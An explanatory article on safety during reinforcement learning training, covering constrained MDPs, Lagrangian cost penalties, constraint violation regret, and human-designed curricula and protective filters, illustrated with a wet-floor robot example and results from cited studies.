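# Human-designed curricula for safer reinforcement learning during training

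## Reinforcement learning, safety limits and curricula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. If the agent controls a real machine, its mistakes can injure people or break equipment before it has learned anything useful. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. One family of remedies borrows the idea of a curriculum, an ordered series of training stages, from teaching. People use what they know about a task to decide what the agent practises first, what protects it while it practises, and when it moves on to something harder.

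Safety during training was easy to ignore for a long time. Most early successes of reinforcement learning came in simulators, where a bad move has no real consequences, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They expected training to move into the real world as tasks came to involve people and systems too complex to simulate well.

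### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot that has to cross a room with patches of wet floor to reach a charging dock illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot is the agent, and its state at each moment is its position, speed and sensor readings. It takes an action, such as turning left or driving forward, which leads to a new state and earns a reward, perhaps one point for every metre gained towards the dock. The new state is not always the intended one, since wheels slip. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the robot docks or the time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that run. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

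The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists mainly of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. Many versions add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less, so the return is R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time step t.

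Nothing in this model keeps the robot off the wet floor. Ray and colleagues give two reasons why subtracting a fixed number of points for every skid is a poor fix. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right deduction. If the deduction is too small, the robot learns to skid, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all, because standing still is the best way to avoid losing points. Second, even a deduction that eventually produces a careful robot doesn't limit the skids during training.

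### Safety as a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves the reward alone and adds a cost function and a cost limit. The cost records unsafe behaviour as it happens. For the robot it could be 1 for every time step on a wet patch and 0 everywhere else. The cost of an episode, C, is a sum of the same form as the return, and with d for the limit the task becomes:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

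Here E is the expected value over the episodes that the policy produces. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this formulation among the most popular ways to express a safety requirement. They attribute its popularity to cost and return having the same mathematical form, so that tools built for one can be used for the other.

The limit applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. Suppose that the short way across the room costs 10, the long way round costs nothing, and the limit is 5. If the short way also earns more reward, the best permitted policy takes it at random in half of all episodes. The expected cost is then exactly 5, but each episode that uses the short way costs twice the limit. In general, the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress this result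 in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* because it rules out some of the usual ways of computing a solution.

### The adjustable penalty

The most common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed deduction with one that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Instead of guessing the fine, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In symbols, the agent maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where the fine λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of learning the algorithm updates the multiplier:

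new λ = max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

with η a small step size. The penalty rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The weakness of this rule is that it raises the penalty only after violations have happened. Suppose the cost limit is 5, λ starts at zero with step size η = 0.01, and the expected costs in four successive episodes are 20, 12, 6 and 4. After each episode, λ is 0.15, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.22 respectively, so the penalty was zero during the first episode, when the expected cost was highest. To reach a value λ* from zero, the rule needs excess costs that add up to at least λ*/η. A larger step size raises the penalty sooner, but the penalty then stays high after the costs have come down. The agent becomes over-cautious, the penalty decays, and the costs climb again.

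Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault from control engineering. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated error, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates around its target. They added two terms, one responding to the current violation and the other to how fast the cost is rising. In their tests, the oscillations shrank and violations fell sharply. They also noted that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

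Later work has not settled the matter. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used 2,480 training runs on eight standard simulated tasks to compare the ordinary update, the controller by Stooke and colleagues without its rate-of-change term, and a multiplier fixed in advance at the best value they could find. No method was best on every task. On a task in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the controller finished training with an average cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the ordinary update had an average cost of 9.1 and a return of only 6.6. With the limit at 25, all three methods finished above it, two of them by about half a point. These figures are for the last twentieth of training, when the penalty has had the most time to take effect. Two 2026 papers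 still address the same instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposes a more elaborate controller to damp it, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that it gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

### When safety counts, and how strictly

A policy can be safe at the end of training even if the agent did a great deal of damage while learning it. Safety during training depends on every policy the agent tried, while safety after training depends only on the final one, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended three measurements for every experiment: the return of the final policy, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. The first two describe real-world events even if the agent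 trains in a simulator, but the third does so only if the agent trains in the real world.

Researchers use two notions of how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. Under the strict notion, the agent must never enter an unsafe state. Under the budgeted notion, which the CMDP uses, the expected cost must stay within a limit. A budget is enough for wet patches that wear down the wheels, while an open stairwell calls for the strict notion. Wachi and colleagues set out seven formulations. The loosest cap the expected total cost, and the strictest require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. One formulation in between caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode.

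The strict notion can be written as a budget of zero, with every unsafe state given a cost of 1. Since costs are never negative, the expected cost can only be zero if the agent has no chance of entering an unsafe state. An agent that starts training with no knowledge will break this limit almost at once. Efroni and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and Ratliff that respects its constraints throughout training with high probability, but it needs full knowledge of the transition function and a starting policy that is already safe. Without such knowledge, something outside the agent has to intervene, such as a person or a shield (a program that blocks actions judged unsafe).

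Some researchers use reversibility as a strict standard, counting an agent as safe if it can always return to where it came from. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots but object that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Similarly, Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, prefer a budget because a strict rule would forbid even small amounts of many real costs, such as energy use, that are tolerable at that level.

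### Constraint violation regret

To compare two ways of training, one needs a single number for how unsafe the training was. Constraint violation regret adds up, over all K training episodes, the amount by which the expected cost exceeded the limit, and counts safe episodes as zero:

Regret = Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − d), for k = 1 to K

where Cₖ is the cost of episode k under the policy in use at the time. With the limit of 5 and the expected costs of 20, 12, 6 and 4 from before, the regret is 15 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 23. Efroni and colleagues analysed this measure in 2020, and Toonen and Simão adapted it for curricula.

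Total cost is misleading because it includes cost that the limit allows. Suppose the limit is 5 per episode, and over four episodes one agent has expected costs of 5, 5, 5 and 5 while another has 0, 0, 0 and 20. Both total 20, but the first agent has a regret of zero because it never exceeded the limit, while the second exceeded it by 15. Total cost also penalises longer training, since an agent that trains for a thousand episodes at a permitted cost of 4 accumulates 4,000 without a single violation. The average cost that Ray and colleagues recommended shares part of this defect, because it also includes permitted cost.

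Setting safe episodes to zero matters as much as subtracting the limit. If safe episodes counted as negative, the four episodes in the example would sum to 15 + 7 + 1 − 1 = 22, and six more episodes at a cost of 2 would lower the total to 4, even though the earlier harm would be unchanged. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and cannot make up for it by driving too carefully in the next. An agent that alternates between unsafe and overly careful episodes could score zero on the signed measure while being unsafe half the time.

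The choice of regret measure affects what can be proved. For algorithms that solve the CMDP by linear programming, Efroni and colleagues proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. They also studied Lagrangian methods, which scale to large problems, but could prove this result for them only under the signed measure. Four years later, Müller and colleagues closed this gap with an algorithm that adds a stabilising term to the Lagrangian. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. The neural-network agents in most curriculum experiments have no such guarantee.

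Regret is calculated from expected costs, so it does not reveal a single disastrous episode under a policy that is safe on average. It also ignores how costs are distributed within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths with similar total cost. One stays in the forbidden zone for eight consecutive steps, while the other never stays there for more than three. Eckel et al. consider long stays in the zone more harmful, and less instructive for the agent, than brief contact with its edge, and propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

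### Curricula

The idea of teaching in stages, which animal trainers call shaping, was applied to machines before it was called curriculum learning. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a neural network learned a simple grammar better when it started small, a conclusion that Rohde and Plaut disputed in 1999. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the practice in machine learning and formally defined it as a sequence of training distributions ending with the full target distribution. Throughout the sequence, the variety of examples keeps growing and no example's weight ever decreases.

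One of their experiments used only two stages. A network learned to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles, training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on the full range of shapes. It made the fewest errors when the easy shapes took up the first half of the 256 training passes. To check that the extra examples were not the cause of the improvement, the researchers trained another network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the one trained in stages.

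In that experiment, people had prepared the examples in advance. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting, so what it learns in one stage affects which states it visits in the next, including dangerous ones. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys work on this setting. In its most general definition, a curriculum is a network of prerequisites, like the courses in a degree, in which every path leads to the target task. Most curricula in practice are a simple sequence. The survey's example is Quick Chess, which introduces children to chess through a series of smaller games, beginning with only pawns on a five-by-five board.

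Narvekar and colleagues divide the method into three parts:

- **Creating tasks.** Someone or something has to supply the intermediate tasks. For the robot these could be an empty room, then a room with one wet patch well away from the direct route, then one with a patch in the way.
- **Ordering them.** This includes the decision when to move on, which may depend on performance or come after a fixed number of episodes.
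- **Transferring knowledge.** What the agent learned in one task has to carry over into the next, for instance by starting the new task with the old policy. Transfer can also hurt: a robot that has only known empty rooms may have learned to drive straight at the dock.

Researchers running such experiments can choose how to count the early stages of training. Narvekar and colleagues note that evaluations often leave out the effort of designing a curriculum, and sometimes the time spent on the intermediate tasks too. For safety during training, the second omission would be serious because accidents in the intermediate tasks also count. Toonen and Simão therefore aim to keep regret low at every stage, not only in the target task.

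They also distinguish four levels of automation, which differ in how much of the work people hand over to an algorithm:

| Level | Who creates the tasks | Who decides the order and timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully hand-made | People | People, before training |
| 2. Automated sequencing | People | An algorithm, before training |
| 3. Adaptive sequencing | People | An algorithm, during training, for each agent |
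| 4. Automated task generation | An algorithm | An algorithm |

Real systems mix the levels, although Toonen and Simão present each one as building on the one before. In their adaptive curriculum, people set the tasks and their order, and the algorithm decided only when each agent was ready to move on.

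## Why the order of training could reduce harm

A curriculum adds training that the target task does not strictly require, and every extra episode is another chance to do damage. The argument that it can still make training safer has four premises:

1. An agent does most of its harm while it is incompetent.
2. Some practice conditions are less dangerous than the target task.
3. Skill gained in those conditions transfers to the target task.
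4. People can recognise such conditions without knowing how to solve the task.

If all four are true, the agent can make its worst mistakes where they do little damage and be fairly capable by the time it reaches the target task.

The link between harm and incompetence is clearest at the start of training, where Toonen and Simão measured a spike in cost. But when harmful behaviour earns reward, an agent can become competent and still cause harm. In a grid-world experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In the benchmark *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot earned reward for circling a point at a set distance. An agent that ignored cost held that distance but stayed outside the permitted area for the entire episode.

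The premise therefore requires an agent whose training penalises cost. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four algorithms of this kind. When a humanoid robot had to move without breaking a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four finished within it, as expected under the premise. Across the tasks, however, the algorithm that learned fastest on average also violated the limit most, so faster learning did not guarantee less harm.

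Safer practice conditions exist only if people can separate the danger from the skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes one way to do this, called bounded exploration. If people know that even the worst action in some region does limited or recoverable harm, the agent can move freely there. For some skills, no such region exists. A robot learning to carry glass down a staircase must at some point practise on stairs with something it can drop. Protections can also fail. An intervention guarantees safety only if the agent cannot get from an unguarded state into an unsafe one in a single step (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*).

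Evidence on transfer is mixed. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on what they see in a 3D world, researchers split a fixed training budget evenly across difficulty levels instead of spending it all on the hardest. Reward rose from 6.65 to 18.82 on one task and from 11.46 to 15.32 on another, while cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90 on the first and barely changed on the second. Tomilin and colleagues tried the same approach on four tasks. It helped a walking robot, a crouching humanoid and, under most algorithms, a robot arm, but it had no effect on a robot driving to goals among hazards. Both experiments were designed to improve the final policy, so they are evidence that skill can transfer, but not that the curriculum reduced harm during training.

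The last premise makes the approach practical, because people who could already write down a good policy would hardly need reinforcement learning. Turchetta and colleagues observe that someone who cannot ride a bicycle can still help a child learn to. In their framework, the teacher doesn't need a policy for the task or knowledge of the student's reward, although whoever designs the protections may need a rough idea of how the system behaves near danger. The premise fails if people cannot see the danger, as in a chemical process where a harmless-looking setting causes a runaway reaction an hour later. It also fails if they misjudge the learner, because a task that looks easy to a person may not be easy for a neural network. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish curriculum designers who understand the agent and its learning algorithm from those who don't.

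Designers cannot simply leave the agent to discover the dangers for itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents a "fundamental negative result" for safe exploration. In a world where the agent can always destroy itself, exploring thoroughly enough to guarantee finding the best policy eventually leaves it destroyed or incapacitated. The paper lists expert demonstrations and intervention by teachers among the ways to explore more safely.

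### The break-even condition

Suppose an agent that trains directly on the target task needs 1,000 episodes to become competent, and each episode has a 0.3 chance of causing harm. The expected total is 300 harms. With a curriculum, the agent first practises for 600 episodes with a 0.05 chance of harm each, for an expected 30 harms. It then needs only 200 episodes on the target task to become competent, which adds 60 and brings the total to 90. But if nothing it learned in practice transfers, the agent still needs all 1,000 episodes on the target task, and the curriculum raises the expected total from 300 harms to 330.

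In general, let direct training take N incompetent episodes, each with a chance p of harm. Let the curriculum take n practice episodes with a chance q, followed by M incompetent episodes on the target task with a chance p′. The curriculum causes less harm if nq + Mp′ is smaller than Np, or

nq < Np − Mp′

The left side is the harm done in practice, summed over all practice stages if there are several, and the right side is the harm avoided on the target task. If the target task is equally dangerous with or without practice, so that p′ = p, the condition becomes (N − M)/n > q/p. In the example, q/p is one sixth, so the 600 practice episodes must save more than 100 episodes on the target task. They save 800, which leaves a wide margin for error.

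If p, q and p′ stand for the average amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit, the same inequality compares constraint violation regret. It gives all harms equal weight, so if accidents during practice are milder than those on the target task, each term must be weighted by severity.

The condition measures what Narvekar and colleagues call strong transfer, which counts the earlier tasks. Weak transfer leaves them out, so the curriculum that transfers nothing would show 300 harms, the same as direct training, and the 30 harms from practice would not be counted.

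The condition covers only the period before the agent becomes competent. If the competent agent still causes harm in 5% of episodes and runs for another 20,000 episodes, it adds 1,000 harms with or without a curriculum. The curriculum then prevents 210 of the 1,300 harms that direct training would have caused, or about a sixth.

### What people can contribute

Human knowledge can enter a curriculum in five forms, shown here for the robot that has to cross a room with wet patches:

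| What people supply | Example | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | A room with its only wet patch far from the route | What makes a room dangerous |
| Protective interventions | A device that stops the robot at the edge of a patch and moves it back | Where danger begins, and which states are safe |
| Live judgement | A person with a stop button | How to recognise trouble in time |
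| Written rules or limits | A speed cap near the stairwell, or a cost limit that changes by stage | Which behaviour, or how much cost, is acceptable |
| A test for moving on | Ten dockings in a row without a skid | Which results predict safety in the next stage |

Practice tasks reduce harm by lowering q. Interventions, live judgement and rules can also lower q, and they can lower p′ too if they stay in force on the target task. The test for moving on determines how long practice lasts and how much the agent still has to learn afterwards. If the test is too easy, the agent starts the target task unprepared. A test that is too hard may keep the agent from ever reaching the target task, as happened to some agents in the adaptive curriculum by Toonen and Simão, so it does little harm but doesn't learn the task.

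### Reliance on protections

A learner that trains with a safeguard may never learn to manage without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. Many trained with a program that overrode unsafe actions, and the researchers tested the finished agents with and without it. Whether agents came to depend on the program varied with the task, and even with the random seed. The pendulum agents did equally well with or without the program. On two-dimensional docking, agents trained with one version of it succeeded in 92% of tests with it and 34% without it.

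Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots with a filter that corrected any action about to cause a collision. When they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes. The paper identifies two causes. The filter turned many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm credited those proposals with an outcome the filter had produced. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained hardly any examples of escaping one.

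One way to reduce a student's reliance on help is to penalise it for needing help. When Hamilton and colleagues penalised each override, success without the program rose to 46% on two-dimensional docking, still well below the 73% with it. On three-dimensional docking, the penalised agents did as well without the program as with it. Turchetta and colleagues, whose students stopped improving under very forgiving protection, instead limited the expected number of rescues. They proved that if the permitted rescues and failures in training together do not exceed the failures permitted afterwards, any policy that respects the training limits is also safe without the teacher. This is because, without the teacher, the student can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or could not save it. The proof does not guarantee that a student will find such a policy.

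Gadipudi and colleagues addressed the two causes. Their agents learned only from the corrected actions. The agents also practiced imitating the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions that no robot had to enter. When tested without the filter, the agents that relied on local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, but some versions that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8% of episodes.

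The protection can also stay in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train and operate behind the same filter with no loss of final performance if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots that experience the filter's effects in training learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) considers protection during operation necessary in any case, because a policy that learned under constraints may still propose unsafe actions. But some protections can be used only during training. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions in a laboratory.

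Reliance is therefore a serious objection to removing protections abruptly, but a much weaker objection to using them. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the agents that performed most consistently without protection had also trained without it, receiving a penalty for each violation. But those agents learned to do without protection by committing the violations that protections are meant to prevent.

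### Dangerous habits from easy tasks

Early training can also teach unsafe behavior. Toonen and Simão warn that an agent that trains too long on an easy task may overfit to it and behave unsafely later, so their fixed schedule moves agents on before they have fully mastered each task. Tomilin and colleagues tested an extreme case by first training agents with no regard for cost, then continuing with safe algorithms. On the robot-arm task, all but one of the safe algorithms ended above the cost limit. The same approach helped the walking robot, however, which had been too cautious when it trained under the limit from the start. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that automated curriculum methods that ignore safety may choose tasks that lead to violations.

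The break-even condition includes this risk. Suppose the agent in the invented example picks up a reckless habit in practice, then needs 700 episodes on the target task to lose it, with a 0.45 chance of harm in each. The total is 30 + 315 = 345 harms, compared with 300 for direct training.

An easy task can still include a hazard. If the robot practises with a small wet patch in its path and is penalised for touching it, it learns to steer around patches from the start. Toonen and Simão designed their tasks on this principle, adding one difficulty at a time and keeping each task similar to the target. This reduces the risk of bad habits but does not remove it, because designers have to guess which features of the target task matter for safety.

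### Practice in a simulator

If an agent can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone, the harm it does while learning seems irrelevant, and so does the order of its training. Simulated training has also become very fast. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Hamilton and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues also ran their experiments in simulators, so none of the training failures that the three groups recorded damaged anything.

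The objection is correct for tasks that a simulator reproduces faithfully, because designers can let the agent fail freely there and judge only the final policy. Training in a simulator and then in the real world is already a two-stage curriculum. In the break-even condition, the simulator is a practice stage with q = 0, so it reduces total harm whenever it reduces the harm the agent later does in the real world.

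The difficulty lies in the second stage. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the gap between simulation and reality as one reason a trained robot may violate safety limits at deployment. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a philosophical paper, adds that a system that keeps exploring after deployment will sometimes try inferior actions, some of which could be catastrophic. Amodei and colleagues thought that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, and suggested that agents could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively outside it. That only works if the designers penalize simulated damage, because otherwise the simulator becomes another easy task that teaches the agent to be reckless.

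The order of training then matters for whatever the simulator could not teach. Suppose simulation removes 700 of the 1,000 incompetent episodes in the invented example. The other 300 take place on the real machine and cause 90 harms. If 100 protected episodes on that machine, each with a 0.05 chance of harm, reduce those 300 to 100, the protected episodes cause 5 harms and the remaining incompetent episodes cause 30, so the total falls from 90 to 35.

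## Sequences of practice tasks designed by people

The simplest way for people to use what they know about a task is to write the practice tasks themselves and put them in order. One method is to work backwards from the target. Suppose the robot's real room has five wet patches, two of them close together, and the robot may start anywhere. To reach the dock safely, it has to drive towards it, go around a patch on the direct route, and avoid gaps too narrow for it. The designer can build a small room for each skill and order the rooms so that each one also requires the earlier skills.

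Toonen and Simão followed four guidelines when they built a sequence of practice tasks. Each task should add one new difficulty, in the simplest setting that contains it. That setting should resemble the target task as closely as possible. Each task should also build on earlier skills instead of going back to teach an unrelated one.

Adding difficulties one at a time lets the designer see which ones the robot needs to practise separately. If a new room adds both a narrow gap and a slippery ramp and the robot starts skidding, the designer cannot tell which one is the problem. Resemblance to the target matters because a policy turns sensor readings into actions. In a room without patches, the sensor readings for patches never change, so the robot doesn't learn how to respond to them. These rules can conflict, since the simplest room that contains a difficulty is rarely the one most like the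 target.

### How untrained people order lessons

The guidelines come from an experiment with untrained teachers. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) asked workers on a crowdsourcing site to design curricula for a virtual dog. The dog had to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three movable objects, while a simulated trainer rewarded or punished its actions. Participants could choose from 94 practice tasks in 16 other layouts, none of which used the target command. They watched the dog train on their curriculum and revised it at least once, but never received a score. After excluding 15 people who had rushed or submitted only one-task curricula, the researchers had 160 curricula from 80 people, averaging 3.4 tasks each.

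Participants favoured the simplest layouts that contained one thing the dog needed to know, such as a yellow room, and the layouts most similar to the target. Peng and colleagues inferred the four guidelines from these choices. Participants also tended to choose relevant commands. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of randomly generated ones. Curricula with more of these concepts worked better.

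The dog needed less feedback to learn the target command after a human-designed curriculum than after a random one or from scratch. This comparison measures weak transfer. Strong transfer also counts the feedback given during the practice tasks, and by that measure the human-designed curricula needed more feedback than the random ones. Length may be part of the reason, because the random curricula had only 2.5 tasks on average.

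People also tend to begin with clear cases. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), had 31 participants teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant sorted photographs of objects by how graspable they were, then held them up one at a time and told the robot whether the object was graspable. The participants did not know that the robot was not actually learning. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. Nobody began with a borderline case. Fourteen showed examples from both ends and moved inwards, fourteen worked along the scale from one end, and three showed only graspable objects.

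A classical theory of teaching recommends the opposite. Two borderline examples, one on each side, locate the boundary immediately. Khan and colleagues showed that this advice fails when the learner does not know which feature matters. In their model, the relevant feature runs from 0 to 1 with the boundary at ½, and the learner picks at random among all the single-feature rules that fit the examples so far. The best pair of examples then lies at a and 1 − a, where

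a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

and c measures how much room remains for wrong rules based on irrelevant features. If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is ½, which is the borderline advice. With ten features, nine of them irrelevant, c averages 3 for the first pair and a is about 0.94, close to the extreme. Every further pair rules out more of the wrong rules. Using the average value of c each time, the best a falls to about 0.82 for the second pair, 0.70 for the third and 0.61 for the fourth.

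A robot with dozens of sensor readings starts in much the same position when it learns about danger, because it has not yet learned which readings matter. This suggests starting with one obvious hazard in a bare room and leaving borderline cases for later. Khan's participants could safely show the robot a photograph of something ungraspable, but a reinforcement learning agent finds out that a patch is slippery by driving onto it, so early hazards should also be mild.

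Neither experiment involved danger, so neither shows whether people can arrange lessons in an order that reduces harm. Narvekar and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had done very little work on how humans design curricula.

### Seven tasks under a cost limit

Toonen and Simão tested a human-designed sequence with harm during training as the main measure. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal in an area with hazards, which it could cross at a cost. Within the cost limit of 5 per episode, the agent could clip the edge of a hazard but not drive through the centre of one or the overlap between two.

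The curriculum had seven tasks, six numbered 0 to 5 and then the target. The agent's sensors and actions stayed the same throughout, so it could transfer its whole policy directly from one task to the next. The tasks differed mainly in where the hazards were. An early task might teach the agent not to drive straight at the goal when a hazard is in the way, and later tasks introduced more and more of the target layout.

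The first version used a fixed timetable. Training was divided into epochs of 1,000 steps, and an epoch could contain several episodes. The six practice tasks lasted 10, 10, 20, 60, 200 and 400 epochs, in that order. Harder tasks received more time, and each task ended somewhat before the average agent would have stopped improving on it. Toonen and Simão chose these times after some small experiments. On a real machine, violations during those experiments would add to the curriculum's total.

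They trained six safe learning algorithms with and without the timetable. PPOLag combines PPO, a widely used general-purpose algorithm, with an adjustable Lagrangian penalty. PPOEarlyTerminated ends an episode when the agent is about to exceed the cost limit. CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost. The other three, CUP, FOCOPS and PCPO, restrict or correct each policy update to keep the policy within the limit. For comparison, they also trained ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and CPO, an established safe algorithm, both without a curriculum.

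This comparison used task 4 as the target, so the curriculum agents spent 100 of their 1,000 epochs on easier tasks. Most of them had lower constraint violation regret over the course of training than the same algorithm without a curriculum, and about the same return. Without the curriculum, only two of the six safe algorithms, CUP and PPOEarlyTerminated, had lower regret than ordinary PPO, which ignores safety. With the curriculum, most of the six did.

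Two algorithms had a higher final cost with the curriculum than without it, although both versions were far over the limit, at around three times the permitted cost or more. PPOEarlyTerminated had little room to improve on this measure because its episodes end before the cost can exceed the limit.

### Moving on when the agent is ready

A fixed timetable moves fast and slow learners to the next task at the same point in training. Toonen and Simão therefore built a second version in which each agent had to pass a test before it moved on. The rule combines two older ideas. Asada and colleagues (1996) moved a robot to the next task when its estimates of future reward had stopped changing much, and Wu and Tian (2017) shifted training towards harder tasks after a success and easier ones after a failure.

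The rule has two settings, κ and β. The program counts an epoch as a success if the agent completed the task and its expected cost was at most β times the cost limit. After κ successes, the agent moves to the next task and the count resets to zero. Setting β below 1 requires extra safety during practice, while setting it above 1 lets agents reach the target sooner. The test uses expected cost instead of the cost the agent incurred, so that an agent is less likely to advance because of a lucky starting position.

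Suppose κ is 3, β is 0.8 and the limit is 5, so the threshold is 4. An agent completes the task in five successive epochs with expected costs of 7, 3.5, 4.6, 3.9 and 3.2. The second, fourth and fifth epochs count as successes, so the agent moves on after the fifth. The failure in the third epoch does not reset the count. Under this rule, an erratic agent that passes one epoch in ten will also be promoted eventually, and no agent moves back to an easier task. A designer worried about erratic behaviour could require consecutive successes, but practice would take longer.

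Toonen and Simão compared direct training, the fixed timetable and the adaptive rule for four algorithms, using each task after task 0 in turn as the target. In their plots of PPOLag on the three hardest targets, the adaptive version had the lowest regret each time, mainly because it reduced the spike in cost at the start of training. The fixed timetable produced a smaller spike than direct training. Both curricula ended with slightly lower return than direct training, but the gap was narrower in the success rate, the share of test episodes in which an agent reached the goal within the cost limit. On the full target task, all three versions succeeded in fewer than three in ten test episodes.

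Most PPOLag and PPOEarlyTerminated agents eventually reached the target task, but many trained with CUP or FOCOPS remained on an earlier one. This makes regret harder to compare, because an agent that stays on an easy task accumulates few violations whether or not it is learning anything useful. The problem is smaller for PPOLag, since most of its agents reached the target task. The paper does not give the values of κ and β, so it is hard to judge whether the test for advancing was too strict or the agents were too unsafe to pass it.

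To get around this problem, Toonen and Simão suggest running the adaptive version first and using its typical timing to set a better fixed timetable, since many agents changed tasks at roughly the same times. A fixed timetable guarantees that every agent reaches the target task. This approach would again require training some agents only to set the schedule, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on real equipment. The same is true of their testing procedure, which tried each agent on the target task for five episodes every ten epochs throughout training. On a real robot, those tests would send an unprepared agent into the conditions that the curriculum was meant to postpone.

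### Keeping what earlier tasks taught

A good sequence helps little if the agent loses its early skills in later stages. In *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of carrying skills from one stage to the next. Their simulated warehouse robot had to reach a target without a map, using laser distance readings and the target's direction and distance. It earned 300 points for arriving and small rewards for getting closer, and lost 100 points for a crash.

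The researchers designed a difficult room with narrow corridors and closely spaced obstacles, then created simpler rooms based on it. The robot practised for 1 million steps in a room with two obstacles, then 2 million in a room with a U-shaped wall that forced a detour, and finally 3 million in the difficult room. A robot trained directly in the difficult room also practised for 6 million steps.

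In one version of the curriculum, the researchers froze part of the neural network after each stage, so that later training could not change it. They froze the first of the three hidden layers after the first room and the second after the second room. In the other version, called fine-tuning, all layers remained adjustable. Both versions used the same rooms in the same order, with the same number of steps.

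The researchers then ran the trained robots in the difficult room and five new ones. They also used a verification program to check the networks against five rules, such as turning right or going straight when an obstacle is close on the left. The program calculated how often each network could break a rule across the whole range of possible sensor readings, including ones that never came up in the test runs.

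| Training | Collision rate compared with direct training | Average rule violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 10.4% |
| Curriculum with frozen layers | 10.1 points lower | 6.9% |
| Curriculum with fine-tuning | 0.8 points higher | 9.4% |

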